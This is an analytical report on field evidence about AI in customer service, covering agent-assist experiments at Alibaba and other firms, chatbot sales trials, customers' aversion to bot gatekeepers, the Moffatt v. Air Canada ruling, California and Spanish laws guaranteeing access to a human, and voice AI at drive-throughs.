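Most workers with access used the assistant sparingly. On average, they sent one of its suggestions, edited or not, in 21.5% of their chats. About 18% of workers with access never used it, and 6% used it in every chat. The effect of access, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, is an average over all of these workers, including those who never used the assistant. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs this figure because giving workers software is easier than getting them to use it.

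The effect of use is harder to measure. A simple comparison of users with non-users would mislead, because workers with poor ratings used the assistant more, and the tool would get the blame for their ratings. Ni and colleagues relied on the random assignment instead. If access changes results only through use, then:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ rise in use caused by access

For the ratings estimate, access to the assistant raised the average share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points, or 0.228. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points. The speed figures come from the same calculation in logarithms, using a 25.4 percentage point rise in use. The researchers also checked the assumption behind the formula and found that workers who had access but never used the assistant performed no differently from the control group.

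The 4.1% reduction in chat length is the effect of using suggestions in all chats rather than none, for workers who use the tool when given access. Workers who avoid the assistant may have good reasons, so a firm that made it compulsory might not see the same reduction.

### Why the best workers at Alibaba got worse

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. In the bottom fifth, access to the AI assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points.

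The researchers' explanation is multitasking. Workers at Alibaba have an average of 2.7 chats open at once. When the top workers used the assistant, they spent 27% more time away from a given chat, busy with other customers. Half of these switches were to the opening stage of another chat. Their replies became 17–19% slower in the later stages, where the assistant no longer helped, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Apparently these workers started one chat quickly, then turned to another while the first customer waited.

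Several other explanations fit the data poorly. The top workers dealt with the same mix of issues as the others, and the assistant identified those issues about equally well. The top workers used its suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, so they were not relying on it too heavily. They didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and had no more chats open than top workers in the control group. Still, the increase in time away is only weakly significant, and Ni and colleagues present their explanation as consistent with the evidence, not as proven.

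Part of the gain in the bottom fifth of workers and the loss in the top fifth may be ordinary drift towards the average. Some workers in the bottom fifth had probably just had a bad month and would have improved anyway, while some in the top fifth had been lucky. Comparing each fifth with control workers in the same fifth would remove this problem. The published regressions adjust for each worker and each day, but do not appear to adjust for how each fifth would have changed without the assistant. The estimated gain of 0.81 points in the bottom fifth is almost the same as the simple rise in those workers' own ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. The overall effects don't have this weakness, because they compare two random groups.

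### Faster replies, and when they backfire

The third field experiment used a tool about as old as the software company's. Zhang and Narayandas (2026) analysed data from December 2020 to November 2021 in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. Over that period, a company gave all its chat workers access to suggested replies, starting on different dates. Neither their experience nor their earlier speed predicted who got access first.

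*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports on an experiment covering 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. With the AI assistant's suggestions, workers replied 22% faster and sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. The estimated reduction in reply time was about 70% for a hypothetical worker on their first day. Having the suggestions was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

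The benefit depended on why the customer had written. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, because the assistant helped workers find out why they wanted to cancel and suggest alternatives. Customers with repeat complaints barely became more positive, as many of them had recurring delivery problems that a better message could not fix. Similarly, the assistant at Alibaba could not change who was entitled to a refund.

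Customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot sometimes suspected that a very quick reply came from another bot, and in those cases a longer delay improved their mood. A firm that has customers talk to a chatbot before they reach staff may therefore lose some of the benefit of giving staff an AI assistant.

Workers had mixed feelings about AI assistants. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas) studies a meal delivery company where workers who only handled chats reported feeling better once they had AI. Those who also worked in other channels felt worse, perhaps because the rest of their work now seemed harder by comparison. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a call centre where the assistant was good at picking out the relevant details when callers rambled. But it produced some redundant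 or inaccurate text, and staff had to learn its quirks and correct its mistakes.

### Does AI always narrow the gap between workers?

In all three experiments, the weakest or newest workers gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the wording of the lowest and highest fifths of workers became more alike after the assistant was introduced. An assistant trained on good workers' chats gives beginners answers that good workers already know.

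A different division of labour can have the opposite effect. *AI and jobs* describes a sales experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 salespeople, in which AI contacted customers first and passed the interested ones to the salespeople. The skilled salespeople benefited most. The less skilled salespeople became slower, because the AI had filtered out the uninterested customers and left the salespeople with the difficult conversations. A service department that lets a chatbot handle the easy contacts might see the same effect.

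Alibaba has since tested an arrangement in between. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 service workers over 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, which made up less than a tenth of the total. These workers still answered the rest themselves and took over from the agent when it got stuck.

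Average chats became shorter, but customers gave the AI agent's chats much lower ratings. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the problem was too hard for the software. When the customer was already angry, they did worse and made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They switched away less often than before from the chats they handled alone, and Wang and colleagues found that these chats benefited. The assistant seems to have distracted Alibaba's best workers, whereas handing whole chats to the AI agent let people concentrate on the others.

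### Why is one estimate 15% and the other 1%?

**The tasks were different.** A technical fault can take 40 minutes to diagnose, and a beginner may not know where to start. At Alibaba, more than three quarters of the chats concerned refunds, and workers followed fixed procedures. Identifying the issue took 36 of the 466 seconds in a chat, so even an assistant that did it instantly would shorten the chat by less than 8%. Customers' delays in replying took up 261 seconds per chat, and the assistant did not significantly change them.

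The 15% figure refers to problems resolved per hour, while the 1.1% figure refers to chat length. Comparing chat length in both studies still leaves a large gap, 8.5% versus 1.1%.

Having **more chats open at once** accounts for the rest of the 15%. Workers at the software company handled 2.4 chats an hour at 43 minutes each, so they had about 1.7 open at a time. Shortening each chat by 8.5% would let them handle only 9% more per hour. At Alibaba, workers already had 2.7 open, and shorter chats did not lead to more chats. Workers with access did not handle significantly more chats a day than the control group in any of the five performance groups, and the bottom fifth handled slightly fewer. Alibaba's software assigns customers to workers, so a worker who finishes early may just wait for the next customer.

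**Take-up also differed**, though the published rates are hard to compare. Workers at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions they saw, and could see many in one long chat. At Alibaba, workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. Adjusting for take-up raises the Alibaba estimate from 1.1% to 4.1%, about half of the software company's 8.5%. But the 8.5% is the effect of having access to suggestions, whether or not workers used them, so adjusting only the Alibaba figure makes the two studies look more alike than they are.

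The Alibaba experiment's four-week length probably matters less. Workers used the assistant more as the weeks passed, so a longer experiment might have found a larger effect, but at the software company most of the gain appeared in the first month.

### What this means for staffing

If the number of enquiries stays the same, a firm whose workers each resolve 15.2% more per hour needs 1 ÷ 1.152, or 87%, of the original working hours, a saving of 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a saving of 12%. The last column below applies each estimate to the large desk described above, with 200 contacts an hour, treating the saving as a cut in handle time.

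| Estimate | Hours needed for work that used to take 100 | Workers needed at the large desk |
|---|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 100 | 25 |
| Software company, access | 87 | 22 |
| Alibaba, access | 99 | 25 |
| Alibaba, a suggestion used in every chat | 96 | 24 |

With the software company's gain, the desk could run with three fewer workers, saving about $65 an hour at the median American wage. With Alibaba's gain from access, it would still need all its workers. Even the 1% gain is theoretical, since workers at Alibaba didn't handle more chats. The small desk would need all three of its workers in every row, because two could not meet the target.

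Zhang and Narayandas measured 22% faster replies, but a firm can't use that figure to work out how many fewer staff it would need, because workers also wrote more and reply time is only one part of the time a contact takes.

A firm buying an assistant at the end of 2026 would get a much better language model than any of these workers had. Its suggestions should be more accurate, particularly for unusual problems. But a better model would not by itself shorten customers' delays or change the refund rules, and the firm could use the same model to answer easy enquiries without staff. A firm deciding today would learn more from a trial that gives the assistant to a random half of its workers than from either the 15% or the 1% estimate.

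### Why these studies do not measure employment

Each of these experiments compares workers within one firm. If the software company had hired fewer people because output rose, workers with and without the assistant would both have had fewer new colleagues, so comparing the two groups would not have shown the drop in hiring. To measure an effect on hiring, researchers would need to compare whole firms, or at least whole sites, with and without the tool.

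Better service may also bring in more enquiries, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, so the firm could still need as many workers as before. The researchers could not observe pay, total demand for labour or the kind of people the company hired. Managers thought some workers had probably earned higher bonuses, but said firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them.

Narrower skill gaps could raise or lower employment. A firm that can train a beginner in two months instead of eight or more might hire more beginners and pay less for experience. It might also use the recorded chats to build a system that handles most contacts without a worker. Neither decision would have shown up in these experiments. The one at Alibaba lasted four weeks, and the day after it ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its service workers, which left no control group for measuring later effects.

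## What happens to sales and service quality when a chatbot answers customers itself?

Unlike an AI assistant for staff, a chatbot that answers alone can serve customers who would otherwise get no reply. The clearest evidence of higher sales comes from these cases. When a large shopping platform gave customers a chatbot instead of a notice that nobody was available, sales to them rose by 16.3%. The same chatbot made no clear difference to sales when compared with human staff.

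### Questions before a purchase

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. The experiments ran from September 2023 to June 2024, so they used language models that are now old. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

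The chatbot experiment ran for two months in autumn 2023 and covered customers who asked a question before buying, for example about a product's features, a promotion or delivery. The platform had few service workers and kept them for problems after a sale, so these customers normally got an automatic message that no service was available. In the experiment, some customers got this message and others got a chatbot that could answer in any language at any hour. Further comparisons added a group served only by human staff and a group whose questions went to staff if the chatbot couldn't solve them. The table shows the averages implied by the published effects.

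| What customers got | Customers | Share who bought | Spending per buyer | Sales per customer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A message that no help was available | 15,457 | 6.0% | $28 | $1.69 |
| Human staff | 15,579 | 7.4% | $25 | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | 29,157 | 7.3% | $27 | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then staff if needed | 14,888 | 7.8% | $27 | $2.11 |

The chatbot raised sales by 27 cents per customer, or 16.3%, compared with no help, though the true gain could be from about 5% to 28%. Some customers may have left because the automatic message annoyed them, which would make the chatbot look better than it was.

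The comparison with human staff avoids that problem. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a 6% loss to a 14% gain. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched the quality of human service. A safer conclusion is that they detected no difference, but their experiment could have missed a moderate one.

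Sales were highest with both a chatbot and staff, at 25% above sales with no help and 11.5% above sales with staff alone. The 11.5% difference is only weakly significant. If it holds up, a shop that already answers every question could sell more by adding a chatbot, provided it keeps its staff for the questions the chatbot can't handle.

### Why the baseline matters

The same technical team built all seven tools, yet their effects on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase. Fang and colleagues attribute most of this variation to what each tool replaced. The chatbot answered customers who would otherwise have received no reply. A tool that interpreted and translated search queries replaced a basic translation system and raised sales by 2.9%.

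The test of AI-written product descriptions supports this explanation well because it compares products within one experiment. Sales rose by 2.1% overall. Among English-language shoppers, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, but did not rise for those with longer descriptions. AI can also do worse than what it replaces. When it rewrote the titles of Google advertisements, it dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival", and the advertisements got fewer views and clicks.

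Two of the other tools were used in customer service, but neither answered customers by itself. One translated live chats between service workers in the Philippines, who wrote in English, and about 200,000 customers who did not speak English. Customers' reported satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Native speakers for each market would have cost the platform roughly three times as much as the Filipino staff.

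The other tool dealt with chargebacks, where a customer disputes a card payment to get the money back. Sellers had left more than half of these disputes unanswered, and a few outsourced workers then responded, mostly with standard templates. The AI tool collected the order and shipping records and drafted a defence for each case, and the success rate rose by 15%. Sellers gained, but more customers lost their disputes, and the figure does not show how many of them were in the right.

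The evidence for both results is weaker than the evidence for the chatbot, because it comes from the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

### More buyers, but not bigger baskets

The chatbot increased sales almost entirely by raising the conversion rate, the share of customers who bought something, from 6.0% to 7.3%, an increase of 21.7%. Average spending per buyer fell by 4.5%, but this change was not statistically significant. Together, the two changes give the 16.3% rise in sales (1.217 × 0.955 ≈ 1.16).

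A plausible reason is that customers often ask about the one thing stopping them from buying. A customer who wants to know whether a charger fits a European socket will buy it if the answer is yes, but the answer gives them no reason to buy more than one. The chatbot's polished or confident replies may also have persuaded people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't have. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the platform did not share the conversations with the researchers.

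The chatbot brought in buyers who would not otherwise have bought anything, and they may have placed smaller orders. That could explain the small drop in spending per buyer even if no customer spent less because of the chatbot. Across the platform's AI tools, customers with few past purchases responded more strongly than regular customers.

If the chatbot had misled customers into buying, returns should have risen and ratings should have fallen. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant change. The share of ratings with four or five stars rose by 4.5%, a weakly significant increase. These results are reassuring, but only some customers leave ratings, and customers may not bother to send a cheap item back across a border. The researchers had no data on whether customers returned to shop.

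### Would a small seller gain as much?

The chatbot experiment covered only goods that the platform sold itself, although the platform also hosts hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses. Many small sellers are in the same position as the experiment's control group, because they can't afford live help in several languages. In experiments that included outside sellers, the estimated gains were often larger for small and new sellers, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

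A small seller would also have to provide the information the chatbot needs to answer customers. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no written description, and small sellers' descriptions may be no more complete.

The costs matter too, and Fang and colleagues did not have data on them. The earlier break-even calculation for a small shop counted only staff time and left out sales to customers who would otherwise get no answer. The experiment gives a rough way to estimate those sales. For every 1,000 customers who asked a question, the chatbot produced about 13 extra buyers. If a supplier charges for each customer the chatbot answers, the shop breaks even when:

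gross profit per order = price per answered customer ÷ 0.0131

To break even, the shop needs a gross profit of about $76 on each extra order at Fin's price of 99 cents, or $38 at HubSpot's price of 50 cents. A shop that makes a gross profit of $60 on a $150 pair of boots would therefore gain at HubSpot's price and lose at Fin's, before any fixed costs. On the platform, the extra sales came to only 27 cents per customer, so neither price would have been worth paying. However, a platform that runs its own software has different costs.

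The figure of 13 buyers comes from a site where only 6% of those who asked went on to buy. The gain could be much larger in a specialist shop where people ask because they are close to a decision. Some of the extra sales may also be to people who would otherwise have bought from a competitor or bought later. A shop owner may not mind taking customers from a competitor, but that gain would shrink if the competitor bought a chatbot too.

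### Do customers mind that it is a bot?

Research before 2025 often found that people distrust software that does a human's job, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Dada and colleagues cite several such studies, including one by Luo and colleagues from 2019, to explain why customers may avoid chatbots. Those studies tested older systems, and more recent evidence is mixed.

In the first trials in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025), participants chose between two service channels that worked identically, except that one was labelled as a human and the other as a bot. The label made no detectable difference, but it did matter when the bot's channel could also fail and the waits were long. In a later version, research assistants played the human workers in a live chat, and participants became slightly but significantly more reluctant to choose the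 bot. Experiments that only change a label may therefore understate how much customers mind dealing with a bot.

Field results also differ. On the shopping platform, customers bought about as much after talking to the chatbot as after talking to staff. At Alibaba, customers rated an AI agent's after-sales chats much lower, as described above. A customer asking about a charger may care only about the answer, while one who has been refused a refund may want a person to listen.

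### Why customers avoid a channel that may transfer them

Kagan and colleagues found that customers objected mainly to the risk of having to start again with someone else, rather than to the software itself. They first asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. More than three quarters of those who had used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who had dealt with a human. But chatbots solved only 34–42% of the problems, while humans solved 79–87%.

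The researchers then turned this trade-off into a game with real waiting and a cash reward. One channel had a queue, followed by a worker who always solved the problem. The other started immediately with a bot that had a known chance of failing, and anyone it failed had to queue for a worker. The average wait in the bot's channel is:

average wait = time with the bot + chance of failure × time in the queue

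Suppose the queue takes eight minutes and the bot takes two, but 40% of the time the bot fails and the customer has to join the queue anyway. Starting with the bot then takes an average of 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 minutes, which saves almost three minutes. Someone who only cared about time would choose the bot unless it failed more than 75% of the time. Participants responded to better odds and shorter waits, but they chose the bot much less often than this rule predicts, even when nothing on the screen identified it as a bot. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion. Part of it is a dislike of uncertain waiting times, and the rest is a dislike of going through two stages, which remained when the researchers removed the uncertainty.

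More people chose the bot when they saw the average total wait for each channel. When waits were short, it also helped if the bot told customers which requests it could not handle instead of always suggesting an answer. The researchers estimate that such simple changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy service department. This figure comes from a model based on the participants' choices, not from a real department.

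The study used participants in a paid online game rather than real customers, and the game's bot did not hold a real conversation. But real customers usually have more at stake, and according to the published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, higher stakes make people less willing to use a chatbot. A better language model helps by failing less often. The firm can also make the transfer to a worker easier for the customer. Dada and colleagues distinguish cold transfers, where the customer has to start again, from warm ones, where the worker already knows the customer's problem. They say chatbots typically cannot provide warm transfers, but Nubank's agent, described above, passes on the full conversation.

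Customers also seem more reluctant to use chatbots after a bad experience with one. In IT-Online's account of the 2026 Gartner survey, 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot, about twice the share who would try one again after a bad experience. If a firm's first chatbot is poor, customers may therefore avoid an improved version later.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

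The best-known case is about a bereavement fare, a discount that airlines offer to people who travel because a close relative has died. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

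Moffatt booked full-price return flights from Vancouver to Toronto, applied for the refund within the 90 days and sent a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This requires five things:

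1. The firm owed the customer a duty of care, which the tribunal found in the ordinary relationship between a business and a consumer.
2. The firm's statement was wrong or misleading.
3. The firm was negligent. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada said that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
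5. The customer lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is part of the firm's website, just as its pages are.

The award was 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. (The tribunal seems to have made a mistake of its own here. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, so Moffatt should have received $10 more.)

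The small-claims ruling does not bind higher courts, and a firm with clear terms and better evidence might do better than Air Canada, which never submitted the contract terms that it said protected it. The case is also of little use for judging language models in particular, since the chat took place before ChatGPT came out and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

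The award was worth about 600 US dollars, which is what the large desk described above saves in wages on roughly 370 contained contacts. After paying Fin's fee, the desk would need almost 1,000 contained contacts to save that much. An error that affects one customer in 1,000 could therefore cancel the whole saving, if each of those customers lost as much as Moffatt and claimed it back.

Most customers would not claim compensation for a chatbot's error. Moffatt spent months exchanging emails with the airline and then went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Customers who give up bear the loss themselves, and it never appears in the firm's accounts.

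### Laws that guarantee a human

California's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). These businesses may not present a chatbot as a human, and must state clearly that it is not one if a reasonable person could be misled. During regular business hours, they must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person.

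When a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once connected, customers should not have to wait more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total.

The law has many exceptions:

- The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.
- Businesses without a telephone service do not have to create one, provided customers can promptly reach a person in another way.
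- Hospitals are exempt for communications about care and billing, as are credit reporting agencies, lines for business customers, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's existing rules.
- Free services with optional paid upgrades are outside the law's definition of a service.
- Emergencies and computer outages excuse a delay.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Commercially reasonable procedures designed to meet the limits count as a good-faith effort, so one long wait would not necessarily be a violation.

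The first draft of the bill to set a time limit was stricter, allowing only five minutes and offering no appointment option, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the time limits, warning in a letter that rigid limits could push staff to put speed before care (CalChamber, 2026). California already had a narrower law requiring food delivery platforms to let customers promptly reach a human if automation can't solve the problem, according to Restaurant Dive.

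Spain has a tougher law, which came into force on 28 December 2025 and gives firms until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) forbids firms to rely only on answering machines or similar systems. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and on average 95% of those who ask must get one within three minutes. Dissatisfied customers can then ask for a supervisor, and the firm has to prove that it met its obligations.

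### What such a rule does to the staffing saving

The time limits add little to the costs of a well-run service department. With the chatbot, the large desk described above has 19 workers and answers 85% of contacts within 20 seconds. By the same formula, it answers 97% within three minutes, which satisfies the Spanish rule. California's limit is much looser, and 16 workers could connect 98% of customers within 15 minutes. The appointment option is even less demanding, because the firm can move calls to quiet hours and keep fewer spare staff at busy times.

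The bigger effect comes from customers who would have accepted the chatbot's help but ask for a person when they can. At the large desk, the chatbot handles 80 contacts an hour without a worker, and each would take a worker 4.2 minutes. The table shows how many workers the desk needs to meet its target of answering 80% of contacts within 20 seconds if some of these customers switch to a person.

| Share of the 80 who ask for a person | Contacts reaching staff per hour | Workers needed | Workers saved, out of 25 |
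|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 120 | 19 | 6 |
| A quarter | 140 | 20 | 5 |
| Half | 160 | 22 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 25 | 0 |

No study has yet measured what share of customers will switch to a human under either law. The experiments on gatekeeper aversion suggest the share could be large, particularly if the button for a human is easy to find and the queue is short. Firms that achieve their containment rate by hiding the telephone number have more to lose than firms that already offer an easy way out of the chatbot, which would see little change. According to PYMNTS, Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so firms that use it may not have to pay for both the chatbot and the employee.

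A three-minute limit would be harder for a small desk to meet. With a chatbot and two workers, the small desk described above answers only 89% of customers within three minutes. It would need its third worker back to meet the Spanish standard, which would eliminate the staffing saving. Two workers would be enough to meet California's 15-minute limit.

Neither limit affects most small firms. The six-person bakery is far below California's threshold of $500 million. Spain's law generally applies to firms with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Meeting one condition is enough, so a wholesaler with 40 staff and €60 million in sales to consumers would be covered, even though many people would call it small. The figures are for the whole corporate group, and the law also covers foreign firms that sell to consumers in Spain.

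The Spanish law covers firms of any size that provide basic services, such as electricity, water, post or passenger transport, with some flexibility for small cooperatives and non-profit organisations. A local bus company with three people answering its phones therefore has to meet the three-minute standard. Other small Spanish firms have no time limit, but general consumer law still requires them to offer direct personal attention if they serve customers by telephone or online.

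## What has automated order taking changed?

Voice AI now takes orders at hundreds of American drive-throughs, and customers there get the right food about as often as when staff take the order. But it hasn't made visits noticeably faster, and it saves staff less than a minute at a time, which makes it hard for a restaurant to manage with one fewer employee. It is still rare outside the large chains. In a National Restaurant Association report from February 2026, 26% of operators used some AI tool but only 6% of restaurants used AI for customer orders, according to Restaurant Dive.

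### From the speaker to the kitchen

Suppose a driver asks for "a number three with chilli instead of fries, no onions, and a small lemonade". A typical voice system works through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The microphone also picks up the engine, the radio and the passengers.
2. The software matches the words to the menu. A "number three" comes with a standard side and drink, and the software has to attach each change to the right item.
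3. It checks that the items are available and asks for anything missing, such as a size.
4. It reads the order back or shows it on a screen, so that the driver can correct it.
5. It enters the order in the till system, which calculates the price and sends the order to the kitchen.
6. If it gets stuck, it transfers the driver to an employee with a headset.

Changes and special requests caused 62% of the wrong orders at restaurants with voice AI in Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025). In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), one customer asked for chilli instead of fries and had to pay for both. Special requests are hard for people too. They were involved in 43% of all wrong orders in the main part of the 2026 study, which covered 13 chains. A screen showing the order helps customers catch mistakes, but only 44% of visits in that part of the study had one.

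The kitchen can also get an order wrong after the software has taken it correctly. If the software takes 95% of orders correctly and the kitchen packs 95% of those correctly, only about 90% of customers get what they asked for. A chain that measures only order taking will therefore report higher accuracy than customers experience.

### How often does it work without staff?

The best independent figures come from Intouch Insight, which sells restaurant chains visits by mystery shoppers, people posing as ordinary customers, and does not supply voice systems. It has made three rounds of 120 visits to restaurants that reportedly use voice AI, the first reported in its *Emerging Experiences* (2025).

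| Round | AI completed the order | Staff stepped in | Other | Correct food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 83% |
| June–July 2025 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 83% |
| June–July 2026 | 64% | 13% | 23% | 91% |

The share of orders that AI completed fell in 2026, but the software seems to have improved. It finished 84% of the orders it started, compared with 77% the year before. The overall share fell because the AI took none of the order on 28 of the 120 visits. Staff may have switched it off at those restaurants, or it may only have greeted customers.

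PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the trade publication QSR Magazine. AI completed 40% of orders without staff, double the previous year's rate, at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, the same three chains Intouch visited in 2026. These rates don't match Intouch's counts for either year, so the two sources may define a completed order differently.

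The improvement in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The exact figure for 2026 is 90.8%, or 109 correct orders out of 120. No whole number of correct orders out of the 92 that AI started, or the 77 it completed, gives 90.8%, so the figure probably includes orders that employees took. The rise from 99 correct orders to 109 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. For comparison, accuracy across the 13 chains in the main study was 89.3%.

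In 2025, service at restaurants with voice AI was about 21 seconds faster than the study's average, but that average included chicken chains, where visits took more than a minute longer than at burger and taco chains. In 2026, Intouch Insight compared restaurants with and without voice AI from the same three chains, and their total times differed by one second (5:14 versus 5:15). Nearly three in ten customers had to repeat part of their order to the AI.

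A low rate of staff intervention, like a high containment rate, can hide mistakes. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports that in January 2025 employees stepped in on 3% of visits at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, and it treats Bojangles' low rate as a sign of a more mature system. But Intouch Insight found that only 78% of orders at Bojangles were correct, compared with 93% at Taco Bell, although chance could explain that gap because there were only 40 visits per chain. A restaurant's intervention rate also falls if a supplier's employees correct orders remotely, which only moves the labour to another company.

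### Where the trials stand

McDonald's is on its second attempt at automated order taking. It tested an IBM system at more than 100 American restaurants and ended the trial in 2024, after videos of botched orders had spread online (Sataua, 2026, *Who's taking your fast-food order?*). By June 2026 it was testing a new system, Archy, at five restaurants (Ellichipuram, 2026, *McDonald's tests AI drive-through system in US*). The wider American launch starts in 2027, according to *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026).

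McDonald's claims that Archy is at least 90% accurate, but PYMNTS notes that this figure is self-reported and unaudited. Reid gives a different 90% figure in *McDonald's Gives Google-Powered AI Drive-Thru a Second Chance*, the share of orders that Archy completes without a human. Reid also cites franchisees' reports of more than a million transactions. Five restaurants taking 550 orders a day each would need about a year to reach that number, so the count may include earlier test sites.

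**Taco Bell** had voice AI at just over 100 restaurants in July 2024, according to *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024). A year later the chain was having doubts. *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (McGraw Hill, 2025) reported that employees were listening to nearly every order so that they could step in. That left little labour to save. The chain still expanded its use of voice AI. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reported that it had a system from the supplier Omilia at more than 890 restaurants by July 2026.

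**Wendy's** has used its FreshAI system since 2023 (Fortune, 2026) and was still expanding its use of voice AI in October 2026 (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*). **Checkers & Rally's** takes 1.1 million orders a month by voice AI. Since January, it has halved the number of orders that need an employee, and it plans to have the system at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

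Chick-fil-A has ruled out replacing its order takers because it considers personal contact part of its hospitality. Its visits took the longest of the 13 chains in 2026, at just over seven minutes, yet 98% of shoppers were satisfied.

### Do customers spend more?

Voice systems offer extras, such as a larger drink, more reliably than staff do. In 2026, shoppers heard such an offer on 79% of visits to restaurants with voice AI, about 20 percentage points more than at other restaurants in the same chains. However, the published results don't include how much real customers spent.

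The extra sales may be small. If one customer in ten accepts a $2 extra, 20 more offers per 100 orders bring in $4, or 4 cents per order. Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, handles more than 100 million orders a year at about 1,000 restaurants, according to The Next Web. That is roughly 270 orders per restaurant a day, so the average restaurant would sell about $11 more a day, before paying for the food or the software. Omilia, which has an interest in the result as a supplier, reports that sales are "on par or better" at Taco Bell restaurants with its system, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026).

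### Telephone orders, messages and refunds at small firms

A small restaurant without a drive-through might buy an AI telephone assistant instead. Telephone orders are harder in some ways because the caller has no screen to check the order on, and deliveries require a name and address, which have been difficult for voice systems in tests.

Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, once phoned a local pizzeria to order a large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant kept treating this as two pizzas despite repeated corrections, and offered no easy way to reach a person. Susskind eventually went to the restaurant, where employees told him the system had a bug, which they later fixed, according to Sataua. A restaurant only learns about such a fault if the customer complains.

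The main attraction for a small firm is answering calls that staff would miss, much as the retail chatbot described above gained sales from customers who would otherwise have had no reply. But a recovered call is not always an extra sale:

extra profit = missed calls × share who want to order × share of orders completed × share who would not have ordered otherwise × gross profit per order

A pizzeria that misses ten calls on a busy evening might gain about $35 in gross profit by having an automated assistant answer them. This assumes that seven callers want to order, that the assistant completes 84% of their orders (the rate for drive-throughs in 2026), that half of these customers would otherwise have called back or ordered online, and that each order brings in $12 of gross profit. Counting all ten calls as recovered sales of $30 each would overstate the gain as $300. The gain could be less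 than $35 if nobody answered the phone because the kitchen was already full. The owner could test this by switching the assistant on for a random half of evenings and comparing total orders, including those placed online.

Ordering by messaging app avoids misheard words and leaves a written record, but the software still has to match the customer's words to the menu. Restaurants have more trouble than online shops changing an order after it is placed, because cooking may start within minutes. A bot that accepts changes therefore needs current information on which dishes the cooks have started.

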